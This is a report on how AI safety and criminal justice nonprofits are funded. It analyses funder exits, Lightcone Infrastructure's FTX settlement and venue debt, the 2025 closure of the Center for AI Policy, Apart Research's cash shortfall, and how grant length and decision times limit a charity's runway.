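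The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organization of Facebook founder Mark Zuckerberg and his wife Priscilla Chan, left the same field in much the same way. In January 2021, it moved its criminal justice grantmaking into what became The Just Trust. InfluenceWatch, a conservative-leaning site that tracks advocacy groups, puts the funding at $350 million over five years. Inside Philanthropy's *Over $83 Million Out the Door in Eighteen Months* reports that the trust credited its grantees with 230 pieces of legislation and public campaigns in 39 states. The trust's own count suggests that money kept flowing after the handover, but it provides little information about any former grantees that the trust chose not to support.

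A handover like this would have been harder in 2024. The sub-causes were mostly too small to support a grantmaking organization with its own staff, although they might have shared one. In criminal justice, the main issue was whether the money could do more good elsewhere, and a seed grant with an end date dealt with that. But in 2024, Moskovitz was leaving because he did not want to be responsible for the work. He had once suggested endowing an independent regrantor, but colleagues persuaded him that the public would still hold him responsible for its grants. For example, he said many people in San Francisco disliked him for supporting the district attorney Chesa Boudin. His only connection was a 2019 grant, for unrelated work, to a group that later supported Boudin.

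### What a long exit costs

A funder that spends money on leaving a field can't spend it on work it now thinks is better. *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy’s Bet On Criminal Justice Reform* notes that Open Philanthropy explained in mid-2019 why other causes looked more promising, and that its criminal justice grants then rose sharply. They included $10 million for the Alliance for Safety and Justice, $4 million for Impact Justice and $3 million for the Essie Justice Group. The review treats these as money spent on a weaker cause, but large grants over several years may also have given the groups time to find other donors. About six years passed between Open Philanthropy publishing its doubts and the end of the seed grant.

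If the best charities in poor countries can save a life for about $5,000, then $52 million could have saved roughly 10,000 lives. The net loss is smaller, because the money presumably did some good in criminal justice too. But if Robinson and Berger were right about where money does the most good, the smooth transition still meant giving up a lot of good elsewhere. Grantees could object if the exit was too quick, but the people who might have benefited from a faster one would never know.

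Long exits can also discourage funders from entering new fields. In the invented example above, exit grants for the seven groups cost $7 million for one year and $14 million for two. The second $7 million could have supported seven other groups for a year. A foundation that expected to pay for two extra years whenever it left a field would have to be more confident before entering one. Many of the sub-causes that Good Ventures left had few other large funders, and a more cautious foundation might never have supported them.

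Donors are also entitled to change their minds about how to use their money. Moskovitz said he would rather leave potential good undone than remain responsible for a community whose choices he often disagreed with. Grantees might prefer him to stay, but a funder who stays reluctantly may leave later with less warning.

A funder can reduce the harm of leaving by giving more time to the grantees that depend on it most. Suppose that only three of the seven invented groups rely on the foundation for their whole income, and the other four have budgets of $4 million, of which it provides a quarter. With $7 million, the foundation could fund every group for another year. For the same amount, it could fund the three dependent groups for two years and the other four for three months. The larger groups would have to make a painful but survivable cut, and the smaller ones would have time to apply to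 several funders. The foundation would need to know what share of each grantee's income it provides, which it could ask before deciding to leave.

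## Lightcone Infrastructure after losing two of its three main funders

Lightcone Infrastructure had already lost one large funder when Good Ventures stopped supporting it in 2024. The Berkeley nonprofit is run by Oliver Habryka and has a core team of six or seven. Besides LessWrong, it maintains the AI Alignment Forum, where researchers discuss technical safety work, and owns Lighthaven, a former hotel that it rents out for conferences and training programmes. It also designed the website for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how AI might develop, and helped build the software that SFF uses to allocate grants.

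Until 2023, most of Lightcone's money came from FTX, Open Philanthropy and SFF. SFF's main donor, Jaan Tallinn, also supported Lightcone outside SFF's grant rounds, so the table includes his help with Lightcone's FTX settlement.

| Source | Year | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTX | 2022 | About $4 million | Shared offices, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum |
| Open Philanthropy | 2022 | About $4.5 million | Support awarded in September |
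| Open Philanthropy | 2023 | $2.59 million over two years | LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects |
| Open Philanthropy | 2023 | $370,000 | Exit grant for Lightcone's other work |
| Tallinn and a related body | 2024 | $1.7 million | Settlement with the FTX estate, partly an advance on later grants |
| SFF | 2025 | Up to $325,000 | Matching pledge for a public fundraiser |

Pollock, in *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us*, puts Open Philanthropy's total at more than $8 million, so the funder probably also made some smaller grants. He also quotes Habryka as saying that Lightcone shrank in 2023 from spending about $8 million a year to about $3 million.

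### The FTX money

The FTX estate's complaint lists six transfers between 3 March and 3 October 2022. Habryka said that Lightcone had spent almost all of its grants by the time FTX collapsed in November. It was partway through renovating Lighthaven, and after paying for the renovation it had no money left by early 2023. It was in the red until about the third quarter of that year.

The estate claimed roughly $5 million. About $4 million of this was grants, and the other $1 million was a deposit that FTX had put up for the purchase of the hotel. The sale closed on 4 November, a week before the bankruptcy filing. The deposit should then have gone back to FTX, but the company holding it could not reach anyone there. Habryka said Lightcone had never owned this money and had tried to put the estate in touch with the company holding it.

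Lightcone offered the estate about $700,000 of the roughly $900,000 it had in cash and other assets. The estate rejected the offer without a counteroffer and sued in May 2024. The suit named the Center for Applied Rationality because Lightcone was then one of its fiscally sponsored projects. It also named Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc., a company Habryka had set up for future work, whose only activity had been opening a bank account with $50 in it.

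Under Habryka's announcement, a commenter asked why Lightcone had not returned the money voluntarily and why it had ignored letters from the estate. Habryka answered that Lightcone no longer had the money, and that every bankruptcy lawyer he interviewed had told him to wait. He had come to think not replying was a mistake. He also thought the law was too harsh on charities. A 1998 American law protects some donations by individuals from clawback, and he wanted it to cover gifts from companies and foundations too. Another commenter pointed out that this would not have helped, because the protection does not apply when the donor meant to defraud its creditors. That commenter was also hesitant to support any reform that left FTX's customers with nothing, since they had received nothing in exchange for the donations.

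By the end of 2024, Lightcone had returned about half of the $4 million in FTX money and spent another 15% (about $600,000) on legal fees. The final payment was nearly three times the offer the estate had rejected, and Lightcone could not have paid it alone. In 2023, it had asked both of its remaining large funders for settlement money, but Open Philanthropy refused and SFF's grant that year barely covered existing bills. Tallinn's $1.7 million came later.

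### Why Open Philanthropy stopped

Open Philanthropy withdrew in two stages. In 2023 it gave $2.59 million for LessWrong and new projects, but only a $370,000 exit grant for Lightcone's other work. The larger sum would have paid for roughly two years of LessWrong, which cost about $1.2 million a year at the time. The exit grant would have covered two months of Lightcone's shared offices and a related project, which together had recently cost about $2.25 million a year. Good Ventures' decision in 2024 then ruled out renewing the LessWrong money.

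Habryka attributes the losses mainly to politics. He says Open Philanthropy was avoiding anything that might damage Dustin Moskovitz's reputation, and Good Ventures would not fund groups that did almost any "rationality community building", even if that was a small part of their work. (The rationality community is the movement around LessWrong, which tries to improve how people reason.) In its 2025 fundraising appeal, Lightcone Infrastructure said its former funders still considered it cost-effective and had left because of political or institutional constraints. It also said Coefficient Giving appeared to keep some kind of blacklist that included Lightcone.

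Good Ventures attributed its exits to limited capacity, and Moskovitz said reputation was one reason among several. Eli Rose, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker who had worked on several of Lightcone's grants, wrote that LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum had been strongly positive for the field. His evidence included surveys in 2020 and 2023 that asked people doing promising work what had influenced them. But he said Open Philanthropy had never decided whether to continue funding Lightcone, because Good Ventures left first, and he didn't know what it would have decided. He also guessed that extra money would achieve less at LessWrong than at many other grantees, since users write most of its content. He had no strong view on Lightcone's other projects.

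Rose's comment is good evidence that Open Philanthropy's staff valued LessWrong, but weaker evidence that they would have funded all of Lightcone. The 2023 exit grant came before Good Ventures' announcement, and according to Habryka, the staff had told him after six months of delays that they would fund only LessWrong. Concern about reputation may have influenced that decision, but the staff could also have thought less of the other work. The difference matters to Lightcone because another funder could ignore Moskovitz's reputation but would still have to judge the venue on its merits.

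### What the venue earns and what it costs

Lighthaven gave Lightcone income that did not depend on grantmakers, but Lightcone took on a large debt to get it. It bought the hotel for $16.5 million and spent $6 million to $8 million on renovations and a neighbouring building. The mortgage is about $20 million, with interest of $1 million a year.

In 2025, the venue cost about $3.6 million to run, including interest, and brought in $3.2 million, leaving a gap of $400,000. LessWrong and the other projects needed another $1.7 million. Lightcone also had to pay $1 million in interest deferred from 2024, so it needed $3.1 million from donors, almost exactly what they gave. Without the interest, the venue would have made a surplus of $600,000 and Lightcone would have needed only $1.1 million in donations.

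The venue's income is still valuable because it provided about half of Lightcone's total income in 2025, and LessWrong has no comparable way to earn money. Lightcone estimated that advertisements on the forum would bring in about $40,000 a year, against costs of more than $1 million. The venue's finances have also improved quickly. In an earlier appeal on Manifund, Lightcone reported that the venue had earned about $1.1 million in nine months and was covering 70% of its costs with just under half of its capacity in use.

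Lightcone's interest and property tax cost about $1.3 million a year even if nobody books a room. The tax is about $300,000 of that, and Lightcone would get a refund if its application for an exemption succeeds. If bookings fell by a quarter, Lightcone would lose $800,000 in revenue. Even if its other costs also fell by a quarter, it would save only about $575,000 and need another $225,000 from donors. A grant-funded group of the same size could cut staff or close a project, but Lightcone would still owe the interest if it did the same.

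The venue also has a main customer, MATS, which booked it for five months of 2025 and paid about $1.2 million, well over a third of the venue's revenue. MATS has since moved its summer programme elsewhere. Lightcone expected to replace the income, since most other events pay more per day, and forecast that revenue would rise by $100,000 to $200,000 in 2026, a smaller increase than it had previously hoped for.

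Lightcone could raise revenue by charging clients more. When it set its prices in 2024, it asked organizations it knew well how much they would pay at most, estimated what hosting the event would cost, and charged the midpoint. A client willing to pay $100,000 for an event that costs $50,000 to host would pay $75,000. On average, clients valued their events at about twice Lightcone's cost, so charging them the maximum would have raised revenue by a third. On 2025 revenue, that is about $1.1 million, enough to cover a year's interest. One commenter suggested charging close to the maximum while Lightcone's survival was in doubt, since its clients would lose the venue if it closed. However, many of the clients are AI safety groups that depend on grants, so higher prices would partly move money from one such group to another.

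### Tallinn as lender and donor

Tallinn, who provides most of SFF's money, also holds the mortgage, which makes him Lightcone's largest creditor. Counting SFF and the mortgage lender as separate backers would therefore overstate how widely Lightcone had spread its risk. If Tallinn no longer wanted to support Lightcone, or lost his fortune, SFF's grants could stop while mortgage interest was still due. Some of the grant money also returns to Tallinn, because it helps pay Lightcone's costs, which included $2 million in interest in 2025.

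Lightcone has benefited from having a lender who believed in its work. It deferred a year's interest during the shortage that followed FTX's collapse, which a bank might well have refused. When it sought a commercial loan against the neighbouring building, worth about $1 million, lenders were reluctant to deal with a nonprofit and offered poor rates. Tallinn may also have a financial reason to keep Lightcone open. Habryka has estimated that the main property might fetch about $15 million as an ordinary hotel or about $20 million as a conference venue. At the lower price, a sale would repay only three-quarters of Tallinn's loan.

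The FTX settlement tied Lightcone more closely to Tallinn. He and the related body treated $1.29 million of their $1.7 million as an advance on future grants. Tallinn pays only half of what SFF recommends for Lightcone until the advance is repaid, which would take about $2.6 million in recommendations. Lightcone wrote in December 2025 that the deduction would nearly be over if its fundraiser met its target. Since the match could account for at most $325,000 of the deduction, this implies that Tallinn had already withheld close to $1 million, from nearly $2 million in recommendations.

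SFF's recusal rules reduce the amount further, since about half of its recommenders have typically had to stay out of decisions about Lightcone because of personal ties. Lightcone's long involvement in the field thus makes it harder to fund through SFF, even when evaluators think highly of its work.

### Asking the public

After FTX collapsed, Lightcone Infrastructure appealed for $3 million to $6 million for the following 12 months. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Jed McCaleb, another cryptocurrency entrepreneur, gave $1 million each in 2023. The writer Scott Alexander gave $100,000. These gifts kept Lightcone going, but most of the money came from two people whose fortunes were largely from cryptocurrency.

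In late 2024, Lightcone set a target of $3 million, enough to cover its running costs and two years' interest. It had raised a little over $2.1 million when the campaign closed on 19 January 2025, and expected another $100,000 to $200,000. Habryka had said that less than $2 million would probably mean closing or making very extensive cuts. Lightcone did not have enough to pay the deferred interest, so it planned to borrow against the neighbouring building. Grants from SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund, part of EA Funds, arrived in mid-2025 and made the loan unnecessary. Habryka did not expect the EA Infrastructure Fund to give again, because its leadership was changing.

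Lightcone had less than a month of runway when it appealed again in December 2025, publishing its accounts and three fundraising thresholds. If it raised less than $1.4 million, including firm pledges, it would probably close and begin selling Lighthaven. With $1.4 million, it would survive by mortgaging the neighbouring building, which would cost about $70,000 a year in interest and another $30,000 to $50,000 in lost income. About $2 million would fund another year at the same level. The target was $3 million, which, at a cost of $2 million a year, would leave six months of runway at the end of 2026. SFF offered to add 12.5% to donations up to $2.6 million, half the rate Lightcone had applied for.

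Donors' comments on the appeal show why individual gifts can change from year to year. One donor who had given $100,000 the year before decided not to give again, partly because he was unenthusiastic about Lightcone's newer projects. A couple who thought they had doubled their gift, to $100,000, said this was mostly because less of their wealth was tied up in private companies. Other donors reported gifts of $1,000 to $10,000, several of them out of gratitude for what they had gained from LessWrong. Because donors decide separately and for different reasons, Lightcone is unlikely to lose them all at once. But it would need 2,000 people giving $1,000 each to raise $2 million, and small donors alone have not come close. The Manifund appeal raised $82,005 towards a goal of $1 million.

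Public fundraising also left Lightcone with little to spend on projects that donors were less keen to support. In 2025, it did less work on grantmaking software than in earlier years because it lacked the money. It still planned to build a system that would let many funders coordinate their grants, partly because it expected large donations from Anthropic's staff.

That plan appears to have become Lightcone Commons. Moskovitz is one of the donors, so his money may reach other organizations through a Lightcone project even though Good Ventures stopped funding Lightcone. Running the platform does not by itself pay for LessWrong or the mortgage. Habryka has said he was not comfortable applying for money from Lightspeed Grants, an earlier Lightcone programme, because of the conflict of interest.

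## The closure of the Center for AI Policy, 2025

Lightcone lost two of its three main funders but found enough other donors to stay open. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington lobbying group, did not find enough donors and closed in 2025, about two years after it started. It wanted Congress to require private safety audits of the most advanced AI models and to create a small government office that could block a model's release if its audit was inadequate.

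### From four volunteers to ten staff

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) began in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. Its launch announcement listed Thomas Larsen as chief executive and said the first money came from private donors and Lightspeed Grants, the earlier Lightcone programme. CAIP was already short of funds, according to the announcement, which also advertised for a policy analyst and a communications director. SFF later supported the group more than once.

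CAIP made its first professional hires in the winter of 2023. Most of the original volunteers moved on soon afterwards, and Larsen left in spring 2024. Jason Green-Lowe, a lawyer whom CAIP had hired to write its model legislation, took over as executive director. He kept his old duties, managed and recruited the staff, and wrote every funding application until October 2024, when CAIP got its first director of development. CAIP reached its full size of ten people in January 2025.

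In 2024, the Center had found it easier to raise money than to hire staff. Several donors gave six-figure sums after a half-hour video call. By Green-Lowe's count, recruiting a new employee took about 80 hours, and raising that person's salary for the year took about one. But a donor who gives that much after one short call is relying mostly on the group's reputation, and may stop just as quickly if that reputation suffers.

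In 2025 CAIP's funding fell by more than half. In May, Green-Lowe appealed to the public and warned that CAIP would have to shut down within 30 days. It needed at least $1.6 million a year, or $133,000 a month, and had about $150,000 in cash. That would pay the staff until the end of the month and leave a little for unused holiday and an orderly closure. He had encouraged staff to look for other jobs. He listed five places that might still provide significant money that year.

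| Possible source | Difficulty | When money or a decision might come |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Very competitive | Decision in June |
| SFF | Planned to limit grants to 501(c)(4) groups | Payment in September or October |
| Siegel Foundation | Had not yet agreed to accept an application | End of 2025 |
| A private donor | Pledge was for a 501(c)(3) partner that did not yet have tax approval | Unknown |
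| Public appeal on Manifund | Competing with dozens of other projects | Not stated |

CAIP would have needed another $400,000 to $670,000 to cover the three to five months before an SFF payment. In the comments under *Please Donate to CAIP (Post 1 of 7 on AI Governance)*, one reader gave $10,000 and another $30,000, together enough for nine days. A third reader admired the work but did not want to give alone, because he thought donating to a lobbying group achieved little if it closed a month later. He would have joined an agreement in which nobody paid unless pledges reached a set total. The Manifund appeal worked that way, but its minimum was $50,000, enough for eleven days.

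Green-Lowe thought that CAIP could not shrink and still do its job. It had two lobbyists for 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees, and they needed policy experts and organizers behind them. When CAIP lacked some of those roles, congressional offices asked whom it represented and it struggled to answer. But it had managed with five or fewer full-time staff for most of its first year. By May it was too late for such a cut, because $150,000 would have paid half the team for only a little over two months.

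CAIP did not receive the money it had asked for. By the last post in the series that began with the appeal, it could no longer pay anyone and had ceased operations. The director maintained the corporation and website in case funding returned.

### Why a lobbying group has fewer donors

CAIP's status as a 501(c)(4) let it endorse candidates as well as lobby, but it made gifts more expensive for donors, who could not deduct them. For a donor who pays 35% tax on the top part of her income, a $10,000 gift to a 501(c)(3) costs $6,500 after the deduction. If she gives $6,500 to a 501(c)(4), it costs her the same amount, but the group receives only $6,500.

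Some donors couldn't easily give to CAIP. Many Americans keep their charitable money in a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that gives them the deduction immediately and lets them recommend grants later. The reader who gave CAIP $10,000 paid from his bank account. He could have given more from his donor-advised fund, but only to a 501(c)(3). Many foundations and employer gift-matching programs have similar restrictions. A former CAIP employee who wrote about the closure estimated that these restrictions put about 38% of American giving out of reach.

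Grantmakers that are 501(c)(3)s can lose that status if they give too much to lobbying groups. Manifund offered to commit at least $50,000 of its small budget for 501(c)(4)s if CAIP's appeal raised that much, but was not sure it could pass on the full $400,000 CAIP hoped for. CAIP tried to get around this limit by setting up a 501(c)(3) partner, which the director thought could take over about 40% of the work, or $640,000 of the yearly budget. The other $960,000 would still have had to come from donors able to fund a 501(c)(4). The IRS had not yet approved the partner when CAIP ran out of money.

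The former employee also looked through published grants to see which AI safety funders had supported 501(c)(4) groups. SFF had done so several times. Open Philanthropy had recommended one large grant, to Americans for Responsible Innovation, and the Future of Life Institute had recently funded a group called Encode. He found no such grants from the LTFF or Longview Philanthropy, though Longview does not publish most of its grants. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, excluded 501(c)(4)s.

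He put direct advocacy at between 1% and 15% of AI safety funding, and someone familiar with the field gave him a best guess of 2.5%. He estimated the field's total funding at $800 million a year, so 2.5% would be $20 million. The same share of the 2025 total in the funder table near the start would be about $14 million. CAIP therefore needed roughly a tenth of the field's advocacy funding every year. Even a grant as large as the $772,000 that SFF recommended for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund in 2025 would have kept CAIP open for less than six months.

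### Mistakes, a high bar and too little money

The former employee began his account expecting to blame funders' attitude to advocacy. People who knew the funding side told him that CAIP's own shortcomings had mattered more, and he concluded that these had played a larger part than he first believed. Several of these people thought CAIP's biggest mistake was hiring too quickly. Some employees did not suit their roles, the team lacked technical expertise, and a reorganization solved only part of the problem. Staff also disagreed about how to pursue the mission, which contributed to the early departure of two founding members.

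This is fairly strong evidence, because he had worked at CAIP and still thought the field needed a group like it. But the people who changed his mind are unnamed, and some of them may have been repeating what funders thought. Green-Lowe denied that poor planning had caused the crisis. He said CAIP had chosen a team size that looked conservative given the money available in 2024. That is a fair defence of each hire when he made it, but CAIP had no guaranteed income and was relying on the same donors to give again.

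Open Philanthropy's rejection email, which CAIP's director published, is the most detailed outside assessment of the organization. Open Philanthropy thought well of CAIP's policy ideas but doubted its "political aptitudes". It found the lobbying record better than it had first thought, but still not strong enough. It considered CAIP good at work an ordinary charity could do, such as developing policy and educating officials, but weaker at lobbying, the reason CAIP had accepted the disadvantages of 501(c)(4) status.

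CAIP's record is hard to judge from outside. In under two years it held 406 meetings with congressional offices. Green-Lowe reported that three offices had accepted its changes to their draft bills, though none of those bills passed. He could not name the offices without breaking Washington's rules of discretion. A lobbying group's best evidence is often confidential, so a funder who wants to check it has to ask people in Washington what they have heard.

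Funders can reasonably hold advocacy to a higher standard than research. A weak research paper usually wastes only the money spent on it, while clumsy lobbying can turn AI safety into a partisan issue or help pass a bad law that Congress never repeals. The former employee accepted this but thought the standard had become too high, since AI was going to become a political issue whether or not safety groups took part. He also blamed grantmakers' backgrounds, since many had been researchers and few had worked in politics.

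Other advocacy groups did receive money, so the standard could be met. Open Philanthropy told CAIP that several organizations were doing great work and that there were not enough donors to fund them all. One SFF evaluator gave much the same reason. Both comments suggest that CAIP ranked below its competitors for limited funding. It might have survived either if there had been twice as much money for advocacy or if it had not made its mistakes.

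Commenters offered two other theories. Press coverage had linked AI safety lobbyists to their wealthy backers, which could have scared some donors away. Many large donors also have money in AI companies, or ties to people who do, and might be reluctant to fund groups that want to restrain those companies. There is little direct evidence for either theory. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, was among CAIP's supporters.

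### Whether the funders copied one another

Green-Lowe named eight funders that had turned CAIP down: Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, the LTFF, Manifund, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the writer Scott Alexander and the grantmaker JueYan Zhang. How strongly these refusals count against CAIP depends on how many of the eight formed their own view. One commenter alleged that a single funder's refusal had led others to refuse. Another disputed this, saying he knew of funders that had declined for their own reasons.

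There is some evidence that funders did not form their opinions of CAIP independently. Some told Green-Lowe they had heard from third parties that CAIP was not a good use of money, and an SFF evaluator wrote that he had relied mainly on what people in Washington told him. Some commenters suspected that the departure of Larsen, who was well connected in AI safety, had put donors off. Green-Lowe agreed that funders had given it too much weight. He believed Larsen had left because political change was harder than he had expected and the daily work did not suit him. If several funders did treat the departure as a bad sign, they could have refused funding at about the same time without talking to each other.

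Other evidence suggests that the funders decided separately. The LTFF rejected CAIP with a form letter in March 2024, when other donors were still giving readily, so it was not following the refusals of 2025. A year later, an LTFF manager objected that CAIP's public messages confused ordinary AI failures with the risk of human extinction, whereas Open Philanthropy's complaint was about lobbying skill. Longview Philanthropy said it had compared CAIP with several other groups it was investigating. The former employee knew of no funder that had dismissed CAIP without at least a brief evaluation.

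The list of eight also overstates how many funders had reached a firm judgement. A Manifund representative commented under the appeal that Manifund had not spoken with CAIP before, and offered to help it raise money, though one of the individuals who give out money through Manifund may have declined. An LTFF manager told the director that he knew too little about CAIP to have a strong view.

A hypothetical example shows why the number of separate judgements matters. Suppose a group is equally likely to be good or weak before any funder looks at it. Any funder who looks closely has a 50% chance of refusing a good group and a 90% chance of refusing a weak one. Eight funders refuse the group.

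| Separate judgements behind the eight refusals | Chance a good group would get them | Chance a weak group would get them | Chance that this group is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight | 0.4% | 43% | 1% |
| Three | 12.5% | 73% | 15% |
| One, which the others copied | 50% | 90% | 36% |

Eight independent refusals would be almost conclusive evidence about the group's quality. If seven of the funders had copied the eighth's decision, a donor would know little more than after one refusal. Funders who refuse because they can't support a 501(c)(4) provide no information about the group's quality.

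Small donors had to make this calculation without knowing which row applied. In the comments under *Please Donate to CAIP*, one reader advised caution about a group that every large funder had passed over. Large funders usually know more than the public and have little reason to publish their criticisms. The advice is sensible for one donor with little time to investigate, but it means that private refusals by a few grantmakers can also discourage the public, which was CAIP's last resort. CAIP's director could not rebut the criticisms because nobody had explained them to him in detail.

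The funders' own records could settle the question, because they would show when each funder decided, whether it wrote down an opinion before learning what the others thought, and whom it consulted. Separate dates and different reasons would support the view that each funder judged CAIP for itself. Notes citing another funder's decision, or evidence that several funders consulted the same two or three people, would support the claim of copying. It would also help to know whether any funder changed its mind after hearing that another had refused. At SFF, comparing the evaluators' first estimates with their revised ones would show how far discussion moved them.

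Funders have good reasons to share information. Eight grantmakers calling the same congressional offices would waste everyone's time, and a warning about a badly run group can save money for a better one. But sharing information also makes funders' decisions less independent. A group that several funders refuse after judging it separately probably needs to change its work. If the funders rely on one another's judgement, however, the group has a form of funder concentration that its accounts do not show. Ten donors who each give 10% produce an HHI of 0.1, but if all ten ask the same person whether to renew, one unfavorable opinion could end all of the group's funding.

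## Apart Research's emergency campaign and the arithmetic of runway

Around the time the Center for AI Policy was closing, Apart Research asked the public for money to avoid closing too. Apart works remotely and brings scientists and engineers into AI safety research. It runs weekend hackathons and invites the most promising teams to a four-week programme called the Studio. The best of these teams go on to a part-time fellowship of three to six months, in which they write a research paper.

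In its appeal on Manifund in mid-2025, Apart Research asked for $954,800 to run for 12 months with eight full-time staff. Its existing funding was due to end in June, and it expected to disband the team if the appeal failed. Staff accounted for $691,200 of the budget and programme costs for $156,000, most of it travel. The other $107,600 covered overheads, including $47,600 for Apart's fiscal sponsor, Ashgro.

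The request comes to about $79,600 a month, so $500,000 would last a little over six months. Apart said it needed at least $238,700 to continue its research and events, which would cover three months. With $120,000 it would have to cut staff and all its programmes, keeping only some automated tools and its place in the field. The request was 40% more than the roughly $680,000 Apart had raised in the previous 12 months.

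### How Apart ran short

An earlier donor publicly asked why Apart had no cash reserve and whether a major funder had dropped it. Apart's leaders replied that they had counted on a grant from the LTFF because Apart had exceeded the requirements of its previous LTFF grant, and that they had not realized how short of money the fund was. According to them, the LTFF manager assigned to the application ranked it second among all those he was handling, but the fund could not afford a grant of that size.

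Apart's leaders had also assumed that its income would keep growing as it had from 2022 to 2024. It did not, and in hindsight they thought Apart might have done better to stay at its mid-2024 size for longer. Slow decisions from funders then left little time to react. The leaders regretted not spending more time with funders in San Francisco and London, because they often learned of funders' doubts only after a decision, when it was too late to answer them.

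Open Philanthropy had always supplied a minority of Apart's income, through a few fairly small grants that Apart's leaders called pivotal. It had not withdrawn any money, although one reader assumed it had. The leaders had expected it to support Apart's growth and did not know why it had not.

Apart had many funders. Companies and foundations paid for specific research projects, and Apart's leaders said such money was fairly easy to find. But it could not be used for hackathons or general operations, for which they saw only three main sources: Open Philanthropy, the LTFF and SFF. A group in this position can look well diversified when all its income is counted together. For example, if it receives $400,000 in restricted grants split equally among six funders and $300,000 in general support split equally between two others, its HHI is about 0.15 across all its income but 0.5 for the general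 support that keeps it open.

Restricted grants can pay for only a limited share of overheads. If every funder capped indirect costs at 10%, as Schmidt Sciences does, Apart would need almost $1.1 million in research grants, more than its whole budget, to cover the $107,600 it has budgeted for overheads.

Apart's leaders wrote this account while asking for donations, so they had reason to dwell on slow and underfunded grantmakers. But they also listed their own mistakes, and the growth was their decision. They employed eight staff on an income that had supported fewer, betting that at least one of three funders would give more. The LTFF's shortage made the bet fail sooner than it might have, but Apart had not saved enough to absorb the failure.

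### Half the staff

Apart Research stayed open, but it was smaller. In November 2025 it reported about four full-time staff and was asking for money again. It wanted about $90,000 for another research project manager, $100,000 for an engineer and $80,000 for a communications hire, and said it could not support all its qualified applicants without more funding.

| Apart's own totals since it began | Mid-2025 | November 2025 |
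|---|---|---|
| Hackathons | 42 | 45 |
| Hackathon participants | More than 3,500 | More than 5,000 |
| People supported in the Studio | 40 | 45 |
| Fellows | 105 | 105 |
| Placements in AI safety jobs | 26 | 30 |

The counts are not fully consistent, since Apart also reported five hackathons since June. Still, its cheap hackathons grew quickly while its fellowship hardly grew. A hackathon cost about $12,500 and could take several hundred people, and Apart thought it could double or triple attendance at little extra cost. Each fellow cost about $5,000 and needed a staff member's time to manage the project.

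During the campaign, Esben Kran, a co-founder of Apart, also moved from chief executive to chairman of the board. Apart told donors on Manifund that he was still interim chief executive while the board looked for a successor, and that he was building Seldon, a for-profit company it called a sister organization. By November Apart was calling him its previous chief executive. A cautious donor might have waited to see who would be in charge, although nobody gave this as a reason for refusing. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's published list of most of its 2025 recommendations shows $53,000 for Seldon Labs, apparently the same company, and nothing for Apart.

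Apart continued its hackathons into 2026, with one on AI manipulation in January and another on biosecurity in April. Apart Research's *AIxBio Hackathon 2026* (2026) invited more than 500 participants worldwide to the April event.

### When to apply again

A charity with 12 months of money may have to apply for more after only five. Suppose a funder takes four months to decide, and an orderly closure takes three, during which the charity gives staff notice, finishes its commitments and pays its bills. If the funder refuses, the charity must still have three months of money left, so it has to apply seven months before its cash ends.

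The time a charity has before it must apply for new funding is the length of its current grant, minus the time a funder takes to decide, minus the time the charity would need to close. Leaving time to try a second funder if the first refuses adds four months, so the charity has to apply 11 months before its money ends.

| Length of grant | Work before the next application | Work if there must be time for a second attempt |
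|---|---|---|
| 6 months | None: it must apply a month before the grant starts | None |
| 12 months | 5 months | 1 month |
| 24 months | 17 months | 13 months |
| 36 months | 29 months | 25 months |

Doubling a one-year grant more than triples the time before a charity must apply again. That time also depends on how quickly the funder decides. If the decision takes about seven months, as in an SFF round, a charity with a one-year grant would have to apply again after two months.

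Applying to several funders at once saves time, and most directors do it, but Apart's experience suggests that this works less well when there are only three funders and one has run out of money. Apart's leaders also hoped to win donors from outside AI safety, but they said this usually takes about two years. A charity on one-year grants therefore has to start looking for such donors well before it needs them and pay for the search with money meant for something else.

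Cutting costs can also extend the runway. At Apart's average of $86,400 per post, halving the staff while leaving other costs unchanged would reduce the monthly budget to about $50,800, and $500,000 would last almost ten months instead of six. But the charity would then have fewer people to do the work that funders will judge it on.

### What a short horizon rules out

Apart's fellowship shows how soon a group can become unable to make safe commitments. If a fellowship lasts six months and a group with a one-year grant may have to start closing after nine, it can promise a full fellowship only to people who start in the first three months. After that, it either turns good candidates away or lets them start without telling them that the programme might end halfway through.

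Hiring is harder still, because the new employee usually has to leave another job. Someone who joins just as the group applies for its next grant can be sure of only seven months' pay, and the group would spend the last three months closing down. The strongest candidates tend to have other offers. Similarly, a 12-month lease signed five months into a 12-month grant runs for five months after the money ends.

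Short grants may prevent research that takes years from ever starting. A director who has to show results after five months will choose projects that produce something in four. That favours testing an existing AI model over building a theory or a large dataset, even when the theory or dataset would be more useful. Over time, short grants could shape a group's research as much as a funder's stated priorities do.

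A nonprofit with a year's funding may still have to limit its growth. When Forethought, which studies how society might manage the arrival of superintelligent AI, published its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), it had enough money to cover its basic budget until mid-December 2026. It was hiring and had strong candidates, but thought it might have to take on fewer researchers than would be best.

A group's outlook can also improve quickly. ALTER, an Israeli nonprofit that works mainly on AI policy and standards, reported at the end of 2025 that it had funding for its basic work through most of 2026 (ALTER, 2025). Six months later, it expected to have funding until the end of 2028, mainly from Coefficient Giving and SFF matching grants (ALTER, 2026). Not all of these grants were final, so the money it had secured would run out much sooner. But a group that expects two and a half years of funding can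 plan research and hiring that Apart could not.

### How much charities keep in reserve

The Nonprofit Finance Fund surveyed 2,206 American nonprofits in early 2025. *2025 National State of the Nonprofit Sector Survey Findings* (Miller, Talansky and Deshmukh, 2025) reports that 52% had three months of cash or less, including 18% with one month or less. Only 20% had more than six months. Under the assumptions above, at least half of these nonprofits would run out of money while waiting four months for a new funder to refuse them, unless other income kept arriving.

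The charities' finances had worsened since the 2021 financial year, when pandemic support was still helping. That year, 39% had three months of cash or less and 29% had more than six. Among 163 charities that answered both surveys, the share running a deficit rose from 13% to 37%, and the share with at least six months of cash fell from 36% to 26%.

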